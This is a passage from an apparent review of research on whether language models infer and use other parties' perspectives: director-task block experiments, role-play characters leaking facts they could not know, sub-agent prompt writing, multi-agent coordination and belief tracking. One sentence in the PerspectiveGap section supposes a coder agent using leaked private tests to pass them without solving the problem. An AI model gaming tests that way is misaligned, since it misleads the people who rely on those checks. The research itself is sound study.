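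This doesn't explain every error. gpt-6-luna moved the hidden block in more than a third of its replies even without the question. Muse Glimmer made a different kind of error, acting on a mistaken idea of what the director could see. It got only about 65% of the visibility questions right, and in 161 of the 163 replies where it moved the hidden block, it had also misreported the director's view.

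### Ruling out simpler explanations

Answering any extra question might distract a model. To test this, the researchers replaced the visibility question with "How many blocks are on the table?". Among the five GPT models that answered it, the rate of choosing the hidden block changed by at most 5.4 points. Qwen's rate fell by 15.3 points, so even this question is not neutral for Qwen.

The increase could also have come from the information itself, since a model that lists the visible blocks also singles out the hidden one. Another version of the prompt told the models which blocks the director could see. Of four models, only gpt-6-sol then chose the hidden block more often, by 20.8 points, and Qwen chose it less often. For all four, asking what the director could see raised choices of the hidden block by 28 to 87 points more than telling them did.

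Three GPT models still chose the hidden block 19 to 63 points more often when the question came after the request to move, and 28 to 95 points more often when it came in a separate, earlier turn. Qwen again behaved differently, choosing the hidden block more often when the question came last and less often when the question had its own turn. The models don't need to write down their answer about visibility before they choose a block, although they may still work it out first while reasoning.

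In the most informative control, the researchers changed the second question from which block the model would move to which block the director meant by "the largest block". With this wording, the visibility question did almost no harm. It raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 percentage points on three GPT models, compared with 49 to 88 points when the same models had to say which block they would move. In a separate run, it lowered gpt-6-luna's rate of choosing the hidden block from 21% to 12%.

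A model can correctly infer what the director sees and means, and still answer that it would move something else. When both prompts included the visibility question, gpt-5.6-terra named the hidden block 8% of the time when asked what the director meant and 91% of the time when asked what it would move. Its visibility answers were about equally accurate in both cases.

Some models also took "largest" to mean the block with the largest number painted on it. That confusion can't explain the main result, because the increase was just as clear in the 120 scenes where the hidden block did not have the largest number.

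### A different reading of the request

Guo and colleagues propose that after a model answers the question about what the director can see, it interprets the question about its own move as being about its own view. In that view, "the largest block" is the one hidden from the director.

The best evidence comes from Qwen's reasoning traces, which gpt-6-astra sorted by the rule Qwen used to pick a block. Two people who didn't know the hypothesis also sorted a sample of 36 traces from Qwen and Muse Glimmer. One agreed with gpt-6-astra on all 36, and the other on 34. Qwen picked the largest block in its own view in 12% of its traces without the visibility question and in 39% with it. In one trace, it reasoned that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks". When the second question was about what the director meant, Qwen used this rule in only one trace in 800.

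The traces also show that asking changed the kind of mistake Qwen made:

| What Qwen's reasoning implied about the hidden block it chose | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| The director can see it | 114 | 16 |
| The director can't see it | 2 | 318 |
| Not stated | 83 | 0 |
| All choices of the hidden block | 199 | 334 |

Without the question, Qwen often chose the hidden block because it had misjudged the director's line of sight. The question led Qwen to work out the director's view in every trace, which nearly eliminated that mistake. But in 318 replies, Qwen then failed to use that view. Asking therefore made Qwen better at inferring the director's view but less likely to use it, and the second effect was larger.

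A trace isn't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, and the GPT models' traces weren't available, so the evidence for those models comes from rewording the request. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" made the six models choose the hidden block less often, by 12 to 76 points. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" made four models choose it more often, by 4 to 31 points.

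The first rewording is a good test because it does not mention what anyone can see. On gpt-5.6-terra, it cut choices of the hidden block from 91% to 15%. If the model had been starting from its own view and adjusting too little, a few words about the director's wishes should not have made so much difference. This favours the explanation that the listener interprets the request differently, at least for the larger GPT models.

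The smaller models fit this explanation less well. Even with the wording about what the director wants, gpt-5.6-luna chose the hidden block in 44% of replies and gpt-6-luna in 63%. The visibility question also still made results worse under this wording, by up to 40 points on the three models tested both ways. If the question affected only requests about the model's own move, it should have had little effect here.

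A model might also choose the hidden block because it infers that the director knows about it. People often ask for things they can't see, and the prompt doesn't rule this out. The researchers therefore replaced "Which numbered blocks can the director see?" with a question about which blocks the director *knows* are on the table. All six GPT models then chose the hidden block less often. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate fell from 92% to 6%.

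Three models often chose the hidden object even after stating that the director didn't know about it: gpt-6-sol in 36% of such replies, gpt-5.6-luna in 38% and gpt-6-luna in 47%. In those replies, they can't have chosen it because they thought the director knew about it. But gpt-5.5, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-5.6-terra could have chosen it for that reason. If so, they may have been distinguishing between what the director could see and what the director knew, rather than ignoring the director's perspective.

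### Survey respondents and earlier answers

Guo and colleagues compare their result with a known effect in surveys. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about people's relationships and one about their lives as a whole, people tend to leave their relationships out of the second answer. Schwarz, Strack and Mai, in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, attribute this to a norm against repeating oneself. The norm applies only when the two questions seem to belong together; otherwise, the second answer tends to be closer to the first. If the same norm applied in the director task, the model would take the visibility question to cover the director's view and answer the second question from its own view.

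This explains why the harm nearly disappears when the second question is also about the director. It is less clear why asking what the director knows does so much less harm than asking what the director sees, since both questions are about the director. Perhaps the contrast is specifically about sight, because the prompt has just told the model that it can see every block. Putting the visibility question in a separate turn might also have weakened the effect by making the two questions seem less connected. Among the three GPT models, the effect shrank on at least one and grew on at least one other. The two questions may still seem connected, though, because they are part of the same conversation.

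The effect in people may also be weaker than the comparison suggests. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* found that topics that came up during an interview had only small effects on the life satisfaction people reported at the end of it.

The October paper also cites research in which asking people whether they will do something changes whether they do it, but these effects are also small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished results. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of 0.06 across 43 trials. For something that half of people do anyway, that is a change of about 3 percentage points. Trials with a protocol registered in advance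 showed no effect. This research makes it plausible that a question can change behaviour, but gives no reason to expect a shift of 88 points.

Question order also affects models' answers in surveys that don't involve perspective-taking. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked four models about nearby and distant affordable housing, randomizing the order of the questions. The order changed the apparent effect of distance on each model's answers, while the estimated change for people was close to zero. The study did not directly compare models with people, so it can't show that models are more sensitive to order.

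A model's own first answer may contribute as well. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open-weight models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer was fixed in advance as "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other. The effect on the second answer is:

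coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If a model says "Yes" to the second question 80% of the time after saying "Yes" to the first, and 50% of the time after saying "No", the coupling is log(4) − log(1), or about 1.39. A negative coupling means a "Yes" to the first question makes a "Yes" to the second less likely than a "No" would.

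In every model, most of the effect depended on a single pattern in the internal activity after the first answer. When Armstrong removed it, at most 17% of the coupling remained. The pattern's influence on the second answer was much less stable, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed it. If something similar happens in the director task, a modest change of wording could turn a helpful first question into a harmful one. This is only an analogy, because Armstrong's questions involved no other person or pictures, and the models answered without reasoning.

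### Stating what the director knows and means

Guo and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so can only be referring to the visible ones. They also tested each half of that sentence on its own. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. The last column comes from a separate run.

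| Model | Neither half | What the director knows | What the words refer to | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-6-sol | 50.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 81.6% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 75.5% | 16.3% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.8% | 6.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

With the full sentence, the figure stayed below 1% for every model in every run. Almost all the remaining choices of the hidden block came from replies that listed it as visible to the director, so those choices were consistent with the models' answers about what the director could see. The visibility question also became nearly harmless. In the three models tested with and without it, it changed how often they chose the hidden block by between −0.9 and +3.0 percentage points.

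Part of the improvement on gpt-6-luna may be unrelated to the sentence's meaning, because an irrelevant remark in the same place, saying that a computer program had drawn the picture, lowered the model's figure by 13.3 points.

The added sentence didn't always lead to the right block either. The six GPT models moved the right block in 53% to 96% of replies, and most of their other choices were the visible block with the largest number. gpt-5.6-terra got 70.0% right with both the visibility question and the added sentence, compared with 90.8% with neither. For seeing what this model does unprompted, leaving out the question works better than adding a sentence to correct for its effect.

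How much the remedy shows depends on the purpose of the test. The second half of the sentence states a conclusion the model would otherwise have to draw itself, much like the worked example that reduced people's errors in the director task. A model that succeeds with this help can follow a stated rule, but may not work out the rule for itself. If it still chose the hidden block, that would not be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. The sentence also makes the test more like the original human version, in which participants knew that the request could only refer to objects both people could see.

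It would be a poor standing instruction for a household robot, though, because a person may ask for scissors they know are in a closed drawer.

### Why the August study found the opposite

gpt-5.5 is the only model in both studies. In August it moved the right block in none of the 12 scenes without the visibility question and in 10 of them, or 83%, with it. In October its scores were 92.9% without the question and 79.9% with it. The scores with the question are similar, although 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The large difference is between the scores without it.

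That suggests looking for what made gpt-5.5 ignore the director in August when nobody asked about visibility. Guo and colleagues note that the August blocks had letters and the models answered with colours, whereas the October blocks had numbers, and that the scenes and prompt wording also differed. The October prompt explains when the director can see a block, which may lead models to consider the director's view even without a question about it. Zhang and colleagues describe their prompts without reproducing them, so it is hard to tell how much of this rule the August models had to work out for themselves.

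Another difference is that the August models answered without writing out any reasoning, while the October models reasoned at medium effort. According to the August paper's abstract, several models did better when they reasoned.

Qwen's traces suggest that the question makes a model work out what the director sees, but also encourages it to interpret the request from its own viewpoint. These two effects could explain why the question helped in one study and hurt in the other. In the August study, most models made no correct moves without the question, so their scores could only rise. In the October study, most of the GPT models were already using the director's view, so their scores had little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. This explanation fits both sets of scores, but neither study tested it. A direct test would give gpt-5.5 the October prompts with its reasoning turned off, or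 the August prompts with the explanation of what the director can see.

Results from short stories fit the same pattern. Asking one model whether Mary knew about the mould helped it predict what she would do, even when nobody gave it the answer. The second question, what she would do, is about Mary, not the model, so the model has no reason to switch to its own view.

None of this explains why the size of the effect varies so much between models. Asking the visibility question lowered accuracy by 84 points for gpt-5.6-terra, by about 10 for gpt-5.6-sol and not at all for grok-4.6, although all three did well without it. The October study used only one request, "the largest block", in one family of computer-generated scenes, at one level of reasoning effort. It is unknown whether the question would also lower accuracy on a different request, such as "the red cup".

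## Speaking and acting with information the other party lacks

The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for an egocentric error that comes from knowing more than the other person. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, tested adults with a story in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers, so that a red one is now where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance that she would look there first at 34% on average, compared with 23% for those who knew only that the violin had been moved.

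The effect is probably smaller than the original estimate of 0.47 standard deviations. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven new experiments and estimated it at 0.20. In their largest experiment, with about 300 people in each group, the two groups averaged 22% and 17%.

A list of containers or answers shows participants the right choice along with the wrong ones. In ordinary conversation, a speaker has to notice without such help that a detail is private and leave it out. In the terms of *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, a speaker who says "the small triangle" when only she can see a larger one "leaks" its existence. What people and models say and do without a list of options is therefore a more direct test of whether they use another's perspective.

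Answer options can also encourage errors. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. Some questions asked whether the character knew of something outside their time or world, such as a modern concept for a historical figure. Others asked for a fact about the same thing and offered four answers plus the option to decline. GPT-4o got 91.3% of the first kind right but declined only 18.9% of the second. It may have failed to stay within the character's knowledge, or treated the question as part of an exam, where declining is rarely correct. As in SimpleToM, the correct answer to the first kind of question was always "no", which may have inflated that score.

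A model may leak information for several reasons. It may fail to infer the other party's perspective, or infer it but not use it. It may do both and still break an instruction to withhold something, or follow a competing instruction, such as a request for an answer. It may also continue the text in a way typical of its genre.

### Scenes that differ only in the hidden fact

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who led the August director study) examined cases where a model speaking freely as a character reveals information the character lacks. Games and simulations often keep a record of what each character can hear, see and understand, and pass the whole record to a model that speaks as one of them. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks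 what they said, the model has to answer as if it couldn't understand the sentence, even though it can translate it.

If the character mentions a warehouse, that could be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one version, for example, the glove is in the church, and in the other the broom is in the stairwell. Each reply gets a score:

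D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own version, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin. Net use is the average of D over all replies, in percentage points.

Suppose a model gives ten replies, five to each version. Seven name something from their own version, one names something from the twin, and two name neither. Net use is (7 − 1) / 10, or 60 points. A model that always suggests looking in the church would score 1 on every glove scene and −1 on every broom scene, so its net use would be zero.

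A model could also score zero by never telling anyone anything. Zhang therefore included versions in which the character can hear and understand the speech, and measured how often the model passed the information on. To check what the model itself understood, Zhang also asked it to translate the foreign sentence and to say whether the character could hear or understand it. Zhang asked each question in a separate conversation, so unlike the visibility question in the director task, these questions could not change the character's reply.

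### What the characters gave away

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, the hidden fact almost never appeared in the replies.

Ten of the 11 models correctly answered, in at least 87% of scenes, that the character couldn't understand the speech. In the scenes they got right, net use was still 68 points. The exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which always answered that the character did understand, so its leaks reflect a misreading of the scene. Two other models often misjudged whether the character could hear.

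Some replies contradict themselves or the model's own earlier answers. In one, the character complains, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." In another, Qwen3.5-9B had correctly answered that the character couldn't hear a remark by Alex, but then had the character say, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, the character reported hearing about the broom in the stairwell.

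A second set of scenes, with invented characters, covered more ways a character could lack information. Net use was 75 points for speech the character didn't hear, 36 for speech in a language the character didn't know, 61 for actions the character couldn't see and 72 for private messages sent to someone else. The leaks persisted after several further exchanges.

The hidden facts also influenced actions. Four models chose which of two places their character would search. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points, depending on why the character didn't know it. The shift in the violin experiments was only 5 to 11 points, but the comparison is loose because those participants gave probabilities for what someone else would do.

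Most of the proprietary models leaked much less. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9 at most. All five still passed on about 99% of what the character was allowed to know, so they didn't avoid leaks simply by saying less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at 26 points when the scene only listed the character's languages and 36 when it also marked the speech as not understood. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far larger than the other 11 open-weight models but leaked as much as they did, at 71 and 78 points.

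### The same limits in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first set of scenes but hardly at all in the second. To find out why, Zhang changed one feature at a time in the second set's prompts to match the first. Changing only the layout of the scene's record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. On 96 new scenes, the same change raised it from 0 to 96 points.

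Other models were sensitive to other features. Changing the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68 points. Rewording the companion's question raised Falcon-H1-34B from 31 to 100 points and Seed-OSS-36B from 60 to 100. Changing all the features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at 1 point or below.

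None of these changes affects what the character can hear. They should not have affected a model that worked out what the character knew and consistently spoke from that knowledge, so Gemma's perfect score in one layout is poor evidence that it will keep a secret in another. Gemma answered questions about the character's limits correctly in both sets of scenes, which suggests that the layout did not make those limits harder to find in the record.

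### Fiction, helpfulness and missing instructions

Zhang suggests that the models are following a convention of fiction. Stories often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters don't notice, so models have learned from many texts that contain more than any one character knows. To test this, Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. Net use was 76 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 81 for speech the character couldn't hear, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play.

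This result could reflect a genre habit but doesn't establish one. An author also has to stop a character from knowing too much, so a model that infers what the character doesn't know but fails to use that inference would leak that information at similar rates in both tasks. A better test would use a genre without an all-knowing narrator, such as a witness statement.

There is clearer evidence that the models were trying to be helpful. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, but 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. Asking for the content therefore explains some of the leak, but about half or more of it remains when the companion doesn't ask for the content.

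In most conditions, the prompt stated what the character could perceive but didn't tell the model to respect those limits. Adding that instruction cut net use for unknown languages from 46 to 23 points in Gemma-4-31B and from 50 to 23 in Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 84. The first two models could apparently withhold more of the information than they did without the instruction.

### Filtering what the model reads

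One remedy is to have the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. Across the 11 models, this reduced net use of the hidden fact by 65% and barely affected what characters said when a translator had made the speech accessible. But it only works if the list is right. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for speech the character couldn't understand, and six models often listed speech as heard when the character hadn't heard it.

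Zhang compared other remedies on six models and 48 scenes. In self-filtering, the model reduces the scene to what the character could observe. In the "character view", a program does this using the game's record, so a hidden action becomes "Alex appears to put something away". The table shows net use of hidden facts in points, followed by the percentage of replies that used the fact when the character was allowed to know it.

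| What the model received | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Unseen action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full scene | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| The full scene plus a written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| Its own filtered version | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
| The scene without the hidden event | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
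| The character view | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

Self-filtering nearly stopped two kinds of leak, but it also removed much of what the characters were entitled to know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who understood Japanese. Deleting the event stops every leak, but the character then can't report that anything happened. In a separate comparison, characters mentioned the observable part of the event in 32% of replies when the event was deleted and in 100% with the character view.

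The character view is the best remedy for someone building a game. It works by removing the model's need to use another's perspective, so it provides no evidence that the model can. It also needs an accurate record of who perceived what, which a game usually has but an assistant reading someone's email may not.

### Deciding what a partner needs to know

A main agent that divides a job among sub-agents must choose what information to put in each one's prompt, because a sub-agent knows only what its prompt contains. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on this task with 110 scenarios. Each scenario describes two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and contains 7 to 13 pieces of information. One piece is a distractor, typically advice on writing prompts, which may help the main agent but is useless to any sub-agent.

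The models did two tasks with the same material. In one, they listed which pieces of it each role needed, and in the other, they wrote the prompts. They passed a scenario only if every role got exactly what it needed. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 55.5% of scenarios when it listed the pieces and 68.6% when it wrote the prompts. The average pass rate across all models and both tasks was 17.2%.

When listing information for each role, models included an average of 2.2 pieces per scenario that the roles shouldn't have had. Some of these mistakes could be harmful. For example, a coder that receives the private tests meant for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Passing on the distractor is closer to the curse of knowledge, because the main agent treats what is useful to itself as useful to everyone.

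Models also left out information that roles needed, failing to give reviewers the shared background 17% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of scenario. A main agent that has just read the background may overlook that the reviewer hasn't. Some prompts put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the sub-agent would see it only after opening the file. This mistake is hard to explain except as a failure to consider what the sub-agent can see.

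The listing and writing tasks resemble explicit and applied questions, respectively, but the gap between them is small. Averaged over the 33 models, accuracy was 18.6% for listing and 15.8% for writing, and 14 models did better at writing. The models therefore fail mostly at deciding what each role needs, not at using a correct decision. The comparison is approximate because the scoring rules differ, and a prompt that paraphrases a piece of information too freely can be scored as missing it.

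Some of the oversharing may be habit, since extra context usually seems safer than too little. But the models had explicit instructions to give each agent only what it needed, so the oversharing was at least a failure to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues decided themselves what each role needed, and other people might judge some cases differently.

Asking for a list first did not reliably fix the problem here either. When three of the weaker models had to write down what each sub-agent needed before writing the prompts, none of them passed more scenarios. Gemini-3.5-flash relayed the distractor far less often, but Claude-haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini relayed it about twice as often.

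### Partners who have to work together

A well-written message may still not help a group succeed. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors each see a different side of a target structure made of coloured blocks. They send messages to a builder who sees only the current board. The builder is always GPT-4o-mini and usually has a short list of correct moves to choose from, so success depends mainly on the directors. A long block may look short to a director who sees only its end, and the others may have to correct that director.

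Fifteen models played the directors on 20 structures, with 20 turns for each. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress, completing an average of 67.5% of each structure. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, reached 63.1%, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6 reached 28.5%.

Nath and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade how well each message took account of what the builder and the other directors knew. GPT-4.1-Mini got the highest grade, 0.787 out of 1, but completed only 31.2%. GPT-4o got 0.706 and completed 58.8%. Nath and colleagues' explanation is that directors who made more use of what only they could see told the builder to remove more blocks, and these corrections used up the turns.

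With only 15 models, this analysis can't establish causation, and nobody checked the grades against human judgments. Some models also asked for removals in the first three turns, before there were many mistakes to correct. The study suggests that considering others' knowledge isn't enough for good teamwork. But it doesn't measure whether directors could infer their partners' knowledge and failed to use it, because they never had to answer explicit questions about what their partners knew. Many failed moves had a simpler cause, such as naming the wrong layer of blocks.

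In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents work together in a simulated house, then answer questions about what their partners know or believe. Each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. An AI agent wrote the tasks, drawing on examples that earlier models had mostly failed, and the hard set used more of those failures than the standard set.

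On the hard set, the seven models passed the belief questions in 45.0% of attempts but completed the tasks in about 5%. None of them completed any task in all three attempts. The gap between belief questions and task completion almost disappears on the standard set. The table shows the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions passed | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions passed |
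|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard set, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. The hard set's belief questions seem to have been easier, since all four models did much better on them. Juneja and colleagues developed the hard set's tasks from cases where models had failed to act successfully, which partly explains the size of the gap between answering and acting on that set.

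Of 40 failures examined, 37 were attributed to poor coordination of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In another case, only one agent knew which table to use. It messaged a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could.

Such mistakes may come from ignoring a partner's perspective or from planning poorly when only a few messages are allowed. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the information. This check rules out physically impossible tasks, but sharing all the information also removes most of the need to plan messages, so the check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

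### Secrets that shape a story

Private information can also affect what a model writes when nobody asks about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

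Many stories used the theme of their secret word, although none contained the word itself. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an old stringed instrument and a bow. The table shows how often the reader picked the right text. In the last column, the writers had instructions to avoid anything associated with the word.

| Writer | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes | Stories avoiding the theme |
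|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 56.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 45.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 45.2% | 50.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |

A score well below 50% also reveals the secret. When told to avoid the theme of "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a furious man smashing things and speeding down a road. A reader looking for patience would pick the other story, but anyone who knew about this tendency could reverse the choice. However, guessers named the word outright in only 2 of 210 trials when the writers were avoiding the theme, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction.

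Genre matters more clearly here than in the role-play study. Stories leave many choices open, such as the setting and the main character's job, and the secret can influence any of them. Essays of similar length have a more rigid structure, and most models leaked little or nothing in them. The models leaked nothing in short jokes, largely because some models kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

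The leaks are also a partial failure to follow instructions. When the prompt gave a word without asking for secrecy, readers picked the right story at least 97% of the time for every writer except Opus. The instruction to keep the word secret lowered this rate by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet but had no effect on Opus, which stayed at 78%. Telling the writers to focus on a different word worked better for Llama. Readers then detected the real secret only at chance, but they could detect the decoy word.

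There is less reason to call this a failure of perspective-taking. The prompt told the models what to hide, so they did not need to work out what the reader knew. A writer can also know that something is secret and still let it influence a story. People have similar trouble. In an experiment on human speakers, also called *Can you keep a secret?*, participants were most likely to reveal confidential information when they were instructed not to and had a financial incentive to comply.

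## Tracking who knows what over a long context

Suppose an assistant has read a month of messages from a team's group chat. Priya left the chat on a Monday, and on Tuesday the others moved a meeting to Thursday. 300 messages later, someone asks the assistant to write Priya a reminder. The reminder begins, "As you know, we're meeting on Thursday." The assistant may have worked out that Priya missed the change but not used that inference, or it may have lost track of when she left.

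In a long context, it is harder for a model to establish that someone doesn't know something than that they do. One message that Priya read giving the new date is enough to show that she knows it. But if she left the conversation before the date changed, the model has to find where she left, notice that the change came afterwards, and check that nobody told her later.

### Four ways for a context to be long

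A "long context" can be long in four ways, and each makes a different part of this job harder.

| What grows | In the group chat | What it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | More messages of any kind | Finding the relevant messages |
| Distance | More messages between Priya's departure and the request | Connecting an early fact to a late question |
| Belief changes | The meeting moves three times and Priya hears about one of them | Keeping old and new beliefs apart, and one person's from another's |
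| Turns | The assistant has already replied 50 times | Remembering who said what, and not building on its own mistakes |

Extra text does the most harm when it resembles what the model is looking for. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that neutral text did not impair retrieval, and that competing passages caused most of the decline as length increased. In the chat, the competing passages would be those about other departures and other meetings. But finding the right passage may not be enough. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), models read the evidence, then distracting text, then a question about maths, general facts or code. Their performance fell as length increased, even when they could retrieve the evidence perfectly. Both results can be true if length does little harm when a model looks up a fact but more when it has to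 reason with that fact.

The distance between relevant facts seems to matter less than the total amount of text. In *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025), accuracy fell as the input grew, but moving two relevant passages up to 9,000 tokens apart had no significant effect. This result does not cover the distance between a fact and the question.

Models can lose accuracy as a conversation gets longer, even when the task gets no harder. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 100-turn task in which models had to keep track of a changing state. When models saw the full history, their accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, but when they were given a verified summary of the state instead, they stayed accurate. The summary removed old text, the model's own replies and any errors in them all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these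 caused the drop.

Longer inputs also don't necessarily come with harder questions. Across 6,550 questions in *Beyond Context Length* (2026), input length had a weak negative correlation with how much evidence a question required (−0.24) and how widely that evidence was spread (−0.18), and almost no correlation with the depth of reasoning (−0.01). A model's score at 128,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle three changes of plan in a short chat.

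### How a model looks up a belief

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which its layers read and update in turn. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses these lists and attention heads to answer questions about very short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Bob knows what is in the bottle, but the correct answer to a question about what he believes is in the cup is "unknown".

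The model answers a question about Bob and the bottle in four steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind.
2. It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", which also holds beer's own label. This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their labels reach the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "beer" and bring back the label "first drink".
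4. The model uses "first drink" to find the same token again and fetch the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. A model processes the story before it reaches the question, so it makes sense for it to leave labels that a later question can match.

The researchers tested this account by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the last token's activity from a layer after the 56th, the original run produced "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the run produced "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both stories. The activity copied from these layers must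 therefore have represented "the first drink".

A sentence such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions" adds another lookback. The model gives the sentence a label and passes a copy to the tokens that follow. It matches the two copies to retrieve information about Bob, which it adds to what Carla knows. To test this, the researchers copied activity from a story in which one character could observe the other into a story in which she couldn't. This changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing the activity at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing it at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they replaced the activity in both places, as expected if the model matches two copies of a label. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information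 the lookback retrieves.

The team found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But they analysed only stories for which the models answered correctly, and every question explicitly asked what someone believed. The names in the question start the search. A request to write Carla's next line might not start it in the same way, which could be one cause of the explicit-to-applied gap, though these experiments did not test that.

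### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

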